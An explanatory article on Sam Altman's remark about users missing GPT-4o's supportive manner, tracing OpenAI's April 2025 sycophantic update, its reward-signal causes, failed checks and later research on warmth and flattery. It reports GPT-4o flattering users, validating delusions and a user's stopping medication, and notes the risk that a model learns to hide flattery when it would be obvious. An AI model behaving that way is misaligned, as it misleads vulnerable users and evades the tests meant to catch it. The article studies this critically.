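# Sam Altman's "heartbreaking thing" remark about users who wanted the supportive ChatGPT back

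## What Altman said, and when

ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, runs on a large language model, a program that composes replies to what users type. OpenAI replaces the model from time to time, and users notice because models differ in manner as well as skill. From May 2024 the default model was GPT-4o, which many people found warm and some found fawning. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which had a reputation for being less eager to please.

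A day later, the journalist Cleo Abram published a long interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on her video podcast *Huge Conversations*. Near the end, she asked him about that reputation. His answer, which became widely known for the word "heartbreaking", was about users who had asked OpenAI to bring back the old, more flattering ChatGPT because nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

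### The remark

Abram had heard that GPT-5 was "less of a yes man", and she asked what would follow from that and how OpenAI steers a model away from such behaviour. The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025) reproduces the whole exchange. InfoCaptor's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5... And What's Next* provides the video's captions with timestamps, which place the answer a little after the 56th minute of a conversation that ran for more than an hour.

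"Here is a heartbreaking thing," Altman began. He thought it was great that ChatGPT had become less of a yes man and gave more critical feedback. But OpenAI had been talking to users while it made those changes, and he found it "so sad" to hear them ask, "Please can I have it back?" Speaking as these users, he said they had never had anyone in their lives support them, or a parent tell them they were doing a good job. They understood that the old manner had been unhealthy for others, "but this was great for my mental health". They hadn't realised how much they needed it. It had encouraged them to do "this" and to make "this change" in their lives, though Altman did not specify either.

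Speaking for himself again, Altman said it was "not all bad" for ChatGPT to be encouraging. He said "the way we were doing it was bad", but that something in that direction "might have some value in it". He answered Abram's second question in one sentence, saying that OpenAI shows the model examples of how it should respond in different cases, and the model learns an overall personality from them.

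Altman wasn't proposing to bring the flattery back, though he didn't tell the people who missed it that they were wrong.

Abram presented her question as a link between Altman's two previous answers, which help explain the remark. About four minutes earlier, she had asked him for a mistake that would change how he worked in future. He chose sycophancy, which he called "the worst thing we've done in ChatGPT so far". A sycophantic language model tends to please users with agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the users' own interests do not warrant. (Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as a model bending its answers towards the user's views.) Altman said that most users merely found the flattery annoying, but that it was encouraging delusions in some people in "fragile mental states". Sycophancy was on OpenAI's list of risks, but the company was spending more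 of its time on others, such as bioweapons. He took the episode as a reason to look at risks with "a wider aperture".

Abram asked when Altman had last looked at his creation and wondered what he had done, and Altman recalled a recent talk with a researcher. He said that people already send ChatGPT billions of messages a day, that one researcher can make "some small tweak" to how it talks to everybody, and that no person in history has had billions of conversations a day. He and the researcher had ended up discussing how to test a change of personality and how to tell users about it. The users' plea followed a change of this kind. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT for everyone at once to protect some people, and this took away something that others said had helped them.

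Altman said other things in the same hour that bear on how much support a chatbot should offer. When Abram asked about raising children in a world full of AI, his advice included supporting them "in whatever they want to do". He also said that ChatGPT is not trying to get people to use it all day, and that OpenAI passes up changes that would increase the time people spend in it, though "sometimes we do get tempted". OpenAI had taken much the same position that week in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), dated 4 August, writing that it wants people to get what they came for and then "get back to your life", though it does watch whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Yet two minutes after the "heartbreaking" remark, Altman described a future ChatGPT, connected to a user's calendar and email and eventually to new devices, as a "companion with you throughout your day". Abram didn't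 ask how he would reconcile such a companion with a product people put down when they are finished, and it is hard to say how he would.

### Whose words they were

Altman didn't name the users or say how many there were, so there could have been a dozen or many thousands. He was summarizing from memory what several people had said, and he didn't say whether OpenAI had interviewed them, read their emails or seen their posts. The remark shows that OpenAI's chief executive had heard such pleas and took them seriously. It relays only the users' own judgement that the old ChatGPT was good for their mental health, so it doesn't establish whether they were right.

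The wording of the users' complaint also tends to change in retellings. By Altman's account, they told him they had never had a supportive *person*. This is a weaker claim than saying ChatGPT was the first thing ever to support them, since they could still have drawn support from a faith, a dog or a diary.

In the transcripts, it is hard to tell where Altman is quoting users and where he is speaking for himself, because he switched between the two without saying so and transcribers added the quotation marks. The sentence about "my mental health" only makes sense as a user's words. The machine-condensed transcript on the site Versolexis gives it as "It was bad for mental health in some ways, but great for others", which turns something users said about themselves into Altman's own finding about the product.

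A smaller discrepancy concerns the opening words. The captions, The Singju Post and Versolexis all have "a heartbreaking thing". Two news reports, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users' attachment* and The Post Millennial's *Sam Altman reveals ChatGPT users want AI to be more personally supportive*, have "the heartbreaking thing". Both reports also have "tell me" instead of "telling me" in the line about parents, so the reporters probably worked from a common text rather than the recording. The transcripts aren't fully independent either, since Versolexis repeats slips in the captions, such as "nth grade" for ninth grade. "A" is still the likelier reading, because the captions stay closest to the recording. The difference is minor, although "the" makes the remark sound like a verdict on the whole affair rather than one sad fact among others.

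### What the news reports left out

The shortest version of the story is that Altman found it heartbreaking that users wanted their yes man back because nobody had ever supported them. It leaves out the users' claim that the old ChatGPT did them good and the conclusion Altman drew.

Reporters mostly kept the first part of the remark. Windows Central put "This was great for my mental health" in its headline, and The Post Millennial mentioned users who said the earlier style had encouraged them to change their lives. Both left out the ending, in which Altman called OpenAI's old way of encouraging users bad but allowed that some encouragement might be worth having. The omission makes him seem only to feel sorry for his customers, when he also conceded that they had a point and hinted at what OpenAI might do about it.

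The Jerusalem Post quoted Altman even less accurately. It presented as a direct quotation a single sentence about people whom "no one ever supported" and who "never received a compliment from a parent", which matches none of the transcripts. It also merged the remark with comments Altman had made elsewhere about young people who tell ChatGPT everything going on in their lives and do whatever it says. The Post Millennial also quoted those comments, but correctly dated them to the month before.

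Those earlier comments were about what Altman called "emotional over-reliance". Emotional reliance means depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it may displace other people or harm the user. This may well overlap with what the users in the remark felt. But a person can miss being told "good job" without letting a machine make any decisions for them, and nothing Altman told Abram suggests that these users had done so. A reader of The Jerusalem Post would think he had described one group of people, when he had described two on separate occasions.

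### When the conversation took place

The interview came out on Friday 8 August, the day after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, amid loud protest over the change. Altman almost certainly spoke earlier in the week, although The Post Millennial, going by the release date, described him as "speaking Friday".

The best clue to the date of the conversation comes about 29 minutes in, when Altman says that OpenAI had "just yesterday" released an open model that runs on a laptop. The transcripts garble its name, but he must have meant gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) is dated 5 August. That puts the conversation on Wednesday 6 August. A few minutes earlier, while explaining why OpenAI needs more computing power, Altman had said that "GPT-5 is going to launch" and that the company would not be able to meet the spike in demand. GPT-5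 launched on 7 August, the date on the journalist Sharon Goldman's report, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025).

Some phrases suggest instead that the interview was recorded after the launch. Abram's first question includes the words "you just launched GPT-5", and she says that she has had the model for "a couple hours". Altman talks at one point as if people already had it on their phones. Early access would explain most of this. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that a couple of weeks before the launch OpenAI had invited him and four other developers to its headquarters, where they signed non-disclosure agreements and tried the new models in front of a professional camera crew. Abram may well have had a similar arrangement. She was also making a programme that people would watch after the launch, so it would have been natural to talk as though it had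 already happened. In her spoken introduction she says that OpenAI has "just released" its most powerful model yet, but this doesn't help date the interview because she could have added the introduction at any time before publication.

Even if Altman's "yesterday" was off by a day and the two of them met on the morning of 7 August, GPT-5 would still have been hours from release, and everyone would still have had GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For the remark to be a response to GPT-4o's removal, both his "yesterday" and his future tense would have to be wrong.

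The backlash against GPT-5 had not begun when Altman made the remark, so Windows Central probably had the order of events backwards when it presented the remark as his explanation of that backlash. Altman said OpenAI had "been making those changes and talking to users about it", which fits an earlier and slower process. The company had withdrawn a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April. On 4 August it conceded in a post, quoted in Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Altman never specified which ChatGPT the users wanted back. They may have meant the April version, or GPT-4o as it was before some later adjustment, or they may have been trying out GPT-5 before its release.

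The order of events is easy to mistake because what the protesters wrote that weekend sounded much like what users had told Altman. The correct order reflects worse on OpenAI. If the conversation took place on 6 August, Altman already knew that some people felt this way about ChatGPT's old supportive manner when the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning the next day.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

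- 24–25 April 2025: OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users extravagantly. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the version as gpt-4o-2025-04-25. Altman's own comment, as Axios reported it, was "It glazes too much" (to glaze is slang for laying on the praise).
- 30 April 2025: OpenAI announced that it had fully withdrawn the update, according to Goldman (2025), who covered the reversal for Fortune the next day.
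- 7 August 2025: GPT-5 launched. As it reached each person's account, GPT-4o and several other older models vanished from it, with what Willison described as no deprecation period at all. Developers who paid for the models through OpenAI's programming interface, the API, kept their access.
- 8 August 2025: Abram's interview appeared. Around noon in California, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. OpenAI would watch usage, he added, to decide how long to keep it.
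- 12 August 2025: GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users. If OpenAI ever did withdraw it, Altman wrote, "we will give plenty of notice".
- 29 January 2026: OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered more control over tone.
- 13 February 2026: OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, again leaving the API as it was.

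Altman had promised "plenty of notice," and users got fifteen days. They had been given none in August, and he had never said how long the notice would be, but fifteen days was a short time for anyone who had taken him at his word. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, by the figure Willison gave, so even 0.1% of them would have been several hundred thousand people.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had restored the model in August because some paying subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work over, especially creative work, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Three days before the retirement, Fortune (2026) reported that some users were setting up their own version of GPT-4o on their computers through the API, which OpenAI had left open.

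## How ChatGPT came to flatter its users in April 2025

GPT-4o's manner changed several times during its fifteen months as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the first year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of two explanations the company published after the April 2025 update went wrong.

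That update produced replies so flattering that people shared them as jokes. Willison's (2025) favourite was the reply to someone who proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" and, according to the title of the Reddit post, told the person to invest $30,000 in it. In a less funny case, recorded in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

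These examples come from users, some of whom were probably baiting the model, so they don't show how common such replies were. But OpenAI agreed that the problem went beyond compliments, writing that the update had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

### How OpenAI trained the update

OpenAI builds each update from a pre-trained base model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a passage but has no settled manner. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Altman was describing this step when he told Abram that the model picks up a personality from examples. He did not mention the next step, where the problem arose.

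In that second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts. OpenAI rates the responses, then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the higher-rated kind. The ratings come from several reward signals, which measure whether a response is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the choice of signals and weights shapes how the finished model behaves.

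OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included fresher data, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say what this signal measured. It was less sure about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general.

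OpenAI was already training ChatGPT on user preferences before the April update added the thumbs signal. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to head-to-head comparisons. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The Journal also reported that early versions that relied heavily on LUPO did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was successful with users.

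### An invented example

Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, and the model writes two possible replies, a candid one saying the plan will lose money and a flattering one calling it inspired. The numbers here are made up. The main signal, which scores accuracy and usefulness, gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5. The user approval signal gives the candid reply 0.3 and the flattering reply 0.9.

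Let *w* be the weight on user approval, so that the main signal has the remaining 1 − *w*. The total scores are then:

- candid reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*
- flattering reply: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two replies score the same when *w* is one third. The candid reply scores higher at lower weights (0.70 against 0.58 when *w* is 0.2), and the flattering reply scores higher at higher weights (0.70 against 0.55 when *w* is 0.5). At those higher weights, training would make flattery more likely, even though the candid reply's lead on the main signal has not changed.

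Changes that are harmless individually can do damage together. In the same example, suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.25 and two separate changes each add 0.05. Either change alone raises the weight to 0.30 and the candid reply still wins, so an engineer who tested them one by one would have found nothing wrong. Both together raise the weight to 0.35, and the candid reply loses.

Real training involves a vast number of prompts, each with its own tipping point, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Still, the example shows that training can produce flattery without anyone intending it. OpenAI's written rules told its models not to be sycophantic. The people who clicked thumbs-up presumably meant only that they liked an answer, and they clicked long before they could know whether the business would fail. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, made much the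 same point when it said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, may have contributed along with training. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text, which by Goldman's account included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. OpenAI didn't blame the prompt in either of its explanations, although editing the prompt was its first step to limit the damage.

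### Why the checks failed

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, and a model that flatters ordinary users would pass them easily. In the A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

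None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk "for a while" and was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it hadn't made that research part of its process for approving a release.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the flattery, although it seems the most reassuring of the checks because it used real people. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. These largely measured the same thing as the new reward signal, so if training had given too much weight to users' approval, the test would have scored the result as a success.

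Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and its numbers, and it launched the model because users who had tried it liked it. The company later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

### The version called HH

Seven months later, the New York Times published a fuller history of that decision, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in A/B testing. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back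 to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to the Times, this happened before the launch. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. It also makes the decision to launch look worse, because it means OpenAI overruled a team that had named the problem rather than one with only a vague unease. The Times also pointed out that Anthropic, a rival company, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

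The Times and OpenAI agree that good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts, but they differ over how much growth had to do with it. OpenAI has admitted that it trained on users' clicks, looked at patterns of use in its A/B tests and released the model because users liked it. It has not said that the rate at which users returned decided the matter. That claim comes from the Times, which reports that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that return visits show ChatGPT is useful.

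The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* retells the story more bluntly, saying that OpenAI optimized the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates". The Times's reporting on HH makes a narrower claim, that return rates helped OpenAI choose among finished versions. Nobody in it says that they served as a reward signal in training. The newspaper also describes an internal goal of raising daily users by 5%, but OpenAI set that goal in October 2025, so it can't explain a decision made in April.

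The distinction matters more for judging OpenAI's motives than it does to users. If flattery brings people back, a company that makes many versions of a model and keeps the one people return to most will tend to end up with a flattering one, regardless of what the training rewarded.

### The withdrawal and the promises

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates OpenAI's first statement to Tuesday 29 April, which fits this timetable better than Goldman's date of the 30th.

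The company said that people were now using a version with "more balanced" behaviour. But Altman had complained on the Sunday that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version, which staff called GG, was one of those. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back any further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. By Altman's own description, then, GPT-4o was still somewhat sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the later update, HH. HH had been available to everyone for only a few days, which is not long for a chatbot to encourage someone into changing their life. The users in Altman's remark were more likely missing GPT-4o as they had known it over a longer period.

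OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and the evidence suggests that it did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model that August, reports measurements of sycophancy before launch and describes a sycophancy score used as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, published in October, added tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI had also promised a choice of personalities, and by November users could pick one. But OpenAI kept using users' preferences among responses to help train the part of GPT-5 that decides which model should answer a question.

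OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates and explain their limitations is harder to assess. An update in May 2026 came with release notes, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a post saying the update improved on sycophancy. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on ChatGPT's new models that August, has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well have tested for it without publishing the results.

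OpenAI's most demanding promise was to block a launch over worrying test results or testers' misgivings even when A/B tests looked good. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, says that OpenAI made no specific commitment not to repeat its mistake. That is a little unfair, since the company made this promise in writing, though it might not keep it. In August 2026, OpenAI ran deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, and the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the disparity. This decision was better founded than the one in April 2025, because the live trials looked for harmful replies as well as popular ones, but OpenAI again went ahead on the results from live use when the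 two kinds of test disagreed.

Tests may also miss sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that a company that trains a model not to flatter may instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Outsiders have had little means of checking OpenAI's fixes. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of them and had arranged no independent verification. More may come out through the courts or regulators. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 attorneys general from 42 states subpoenaed the company's records on sycophancy and user retention.

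### Approval and gratitude as evidence

The thanks that Altman passed on to Abram were also user feedback. They deserve more weight than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which rates a single answer, because these users were looking back on what ChatGPT had done for them. But gratitude can mislead just as approval can. In March 2025, a month before the update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of them also believed that it was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and the company came to treat the emails as a warning. OpenAI would have needed evidence of how its grateful users fared to learn whether the old ChatGPT had served them well.

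## Whether a chatbot can encourage people without flattering them

When Altman told Abram that OpenAI's way of encouraging people had been bad but that something like it might be worth having, he was making an argument, though he didn't set it out as one. It has four steps:

1. Some people have nobody who encourages them.
2. The old ChatGPT's encouragement helped some of these people.
3. The harm came from the way ChatGPT encouraged people, which was to approve of too much.
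4. So a model could keep the encouragement and drop the harm.

The claim that some people have nobody is the easiest to accept. People who feel unsupported may overlook support they do have, and Altman had only the users' word for it. But the claim only has to be true of some people, and among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users there must be many who really are on their own.

### Whether the encouragement helped

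The claim that ChatGPT helped these users also rests on their own word, and experiments suggest that people misjudge flattering advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved.

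The people who got endorsing replies rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they thought the replies were better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

This is a reason to doubt that the gratitude of Altman's users means ChatGPT helped them, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was bad for them. In a quarrel, endorsement can make someone overlook the other person's side, but someone who finally applies for a course after years of hesitation may be wronging nobody. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the results show only how endorsement compares with disapproval. Altman's users also reported changes in their lives, and someone could in principle check how those turned out.

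### Praise that everyone gets

Perhaps approving of everything *was* the encouragement, and nothing would remain without it. If a model calls every novel brilliant, its praise carries no information about yours. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point exact. Suppose one first novel in ten is good, and let *p* be the chance that the model praises a good novel and *q* the chance that it praises a weak one. The probability that a praised novel is good is then:

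0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 0.9*q*)

If the model praises every novel, the probability that a praised novel is good is 0.1, the same as before the author asked. If it praises 90% of good novels and 20% of weak ones, that probability rises to one third. Praise is evidence of quality only if the model sometimes withholds it. On this view, the old ChatGPT's praise moved people because they didn't realise everybody else was getting it too, and an honest model couldn't rely on that misunderstanding.

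But encouragement does more than grade people. A child whose parent says "good job" learns that someone noticed and gets a reason to carry on, even if they learn very little about how they rank against other children. A chatbot can offer something like this to almost everyone without lying, since almost everyone who finishes a novel has worked hard at it, though it may not mean as much coming from a machine. The objection still applies to praise presented as a judgment of quality, and much of the praise people enjoyed from GPT-4o may well have been of that kind.

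### Warmth, encouragement, agreement and flattery

Warmth, encouragement, agreement and flattery are different things. Warmth is a friendly, caring tone. Encouragement is support for someone's efforts or worth, and it doesn't require saying anything false or endorsing a bad decision. Agreement is taking the user's side on a question, whether or not the user is right. Flattery is more praise than the person or their work deserves.

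Researchers make similar distinctions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a user's false claim from agreement with a true one, and treats lavish praise of the user as a third behaviour. A model can therefore flatter someone without changing its position on anything. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that models' excessive praise is mostly for users' work, not for the users themselves.

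If a beginner shows ChatGPT a poor first novel, telling her it is ready for publishers would be flattery. The model can encourage her by saying that finishing a draft is hard and that the scenes with the grandmother are the best in the book, provided they are. If she asks about sending it out, the model also has to say clearly that it isn't ready. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores honesty and support separately, counts it as a failure when a model opens with "the draft looks good" and buries its main objection among minor edits.

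Someone who is proud of having left a cruel partner deserves agreement as well as warmth. If their account is accurate, "that took courage" is true, and a model that OpenAI had trained to hold back approval would let them down. But the model has only one side of the story. It can support the decision based on what the person has described, without adding to that account. Pulipaka and colleagues would fail a model for calling a user "traumatized" when the user had mentioned only frustration, and by the same reasoning the model should not diagnose the partner.

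When a person is proud of having stopped prescribed medication, congratulating them endorses the decision. A model can still be warm while taking seriously whatever made the pills hard to live with, asking whether a doctor knows, and explaining that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous. The April 2025 update did none of this when it told a user in this position that it was proud of them. Congratulations might have been fine if a doctor had agreed to the change. Banning certain phrases wouldn't solve the problem, because whether kind words are right or dangerous depends on facts that the model may have to ask for.

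### Tone or endorsement

Cheng and colleagues tested tone and endorsement separately. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute in which Reddit forum readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement raised people's sense of being right by about 62% and cut their willingness to make amends by about 28%. Style made no significant difference to either.

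This supports Altman's view that the harm came from how ChatGPT encouraged people, since it attributes the harm to endorsement rather than to the friendly tone. But the warm style also didn't significantly change how highly participants rated the replies or whether they would come back, which is a problem for his hope of keeping the good part. Participants liked hearing that they were right. If the users in the remark were the same, a warm but candid ChatGPT wouldn't give them back what they missed. This is only a reason for doubt, because tone may matter more over months of conversation than in one reply to an imaginary dispute.

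People may not be able to tell encouragement from flattery by feel. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, higher sycophancy scores were associated with higher empathy ratings. Raters disliked fawning but liked excitement.

Chatbots also very often endorse what users have done. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In an example highlighted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

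### Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

Training a model to be warm without flattering people is harder than distinguishing warmth from flattery on paper. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

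On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points must describe particular models and conditions, since the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and the warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call it "an interesting response". The result for sad users matters most here, because people with nobody to support them are likely to turn to ChatGPT when they are low.

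To check that warmth was the cause, and not the extra training, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold-trained models did about as well as the originals or better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, doubt that training a chatbot to be warm makes it less accurate. They trained three small models on two versions of 15,870 conversations from the same source, one with replies rewritten to be warmer and one with the original replies. Training on the original replies hurt performance about as much or more. One DeepSeek model's score on a trivia test fell from 49% to 44% after warm training, and to 35% after training on the originals. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and single-question tests.

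The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The one model of that size in the earlier study was also the only one to lose general knowledge after warm training. In small models, the damage from any extra training may hide the effect of tone. The cold-trained models that kept their accuracy were all much larger. Neither team trained a large model on the original replies, which would be the clearest test.

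Shi and colleagues also trained models to match their tone to the task: direct for maths, firm when users were seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. All three models did better on a test of honesty under pressure after this training than after training for warmth throughout (51% against 22% for the Qwen model). The firm examples probably taught disagreement as well as tone, so tone may not explain all of the improvement. Sycophancy changed little, with the Llama model resisting the user's view in 3.7% of cases before the training and 9.6% after it.

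### Late-2026 models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight leading models of 2026 in longer conversations. In their benchmark, one AI model plays a user who presses for a particular answer over five messages, and another scores the replies. In 390 scenarios the score is for sycophancy, and in 110 it is for whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared without distorting it or overriding their choices. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with three sets of instructions:

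| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Sycophancy failures | Failures of support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and suitably warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios, so GPT-6 Astra was close to the best. Telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first almost eliminated its sycophancy but made it colder. The balanced instructions removed about two thirds of the sycophancy without reducing support, and three other models showed the same pattern.

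This is the most direct evidence that a model can flatter less without becoming cold, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced instructions against their own scoring rules. They also chose scenarios that were hard to pass, so 27.4% is not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra is sycophantic in everyday use. Almost all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, which suggests that tests that check only the first reply miss most of the problem.

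### Whether GPT-4o's successors lost empathy

Many users who protested GPT-4o's removal said the newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies out of 10.

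Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83, with no significant difference. Crisis recognition improved from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to refer people to their doctor when they asked about stopping medication may have come across as care.

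The study doesn't show that the users were wrong. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which could have evened out the difference people were complaining about. GPT-5-mini is the smallest of its generation, and many of the protesters were paying customers who would have had larger models. No human rated the replies, and the first author founded the company that owns the scoring tool. Most importantly, the study scored how well models recognised and reflected feelings, not how much praise or enthusiasm they gave. The users Altman described missed being told they were doing a good job, and a model could match GPT-4o on empathy while giving that praise far less often.

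### OpenAI's changes of tone

OpenAI first made ChatGPT less sycophantic and then made it warmer. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on prepared conversations and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements of live use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. About a week after the launch, OpenAI responded to complaints that GPT-5 was too formal by adding small touches such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Altman had hoped for roughly this result, though praise like "Good question" carries no information if everyone gets it.

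OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With these models, users could pick a base style, such as Friendly, and adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. OpenAI also promised to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses".

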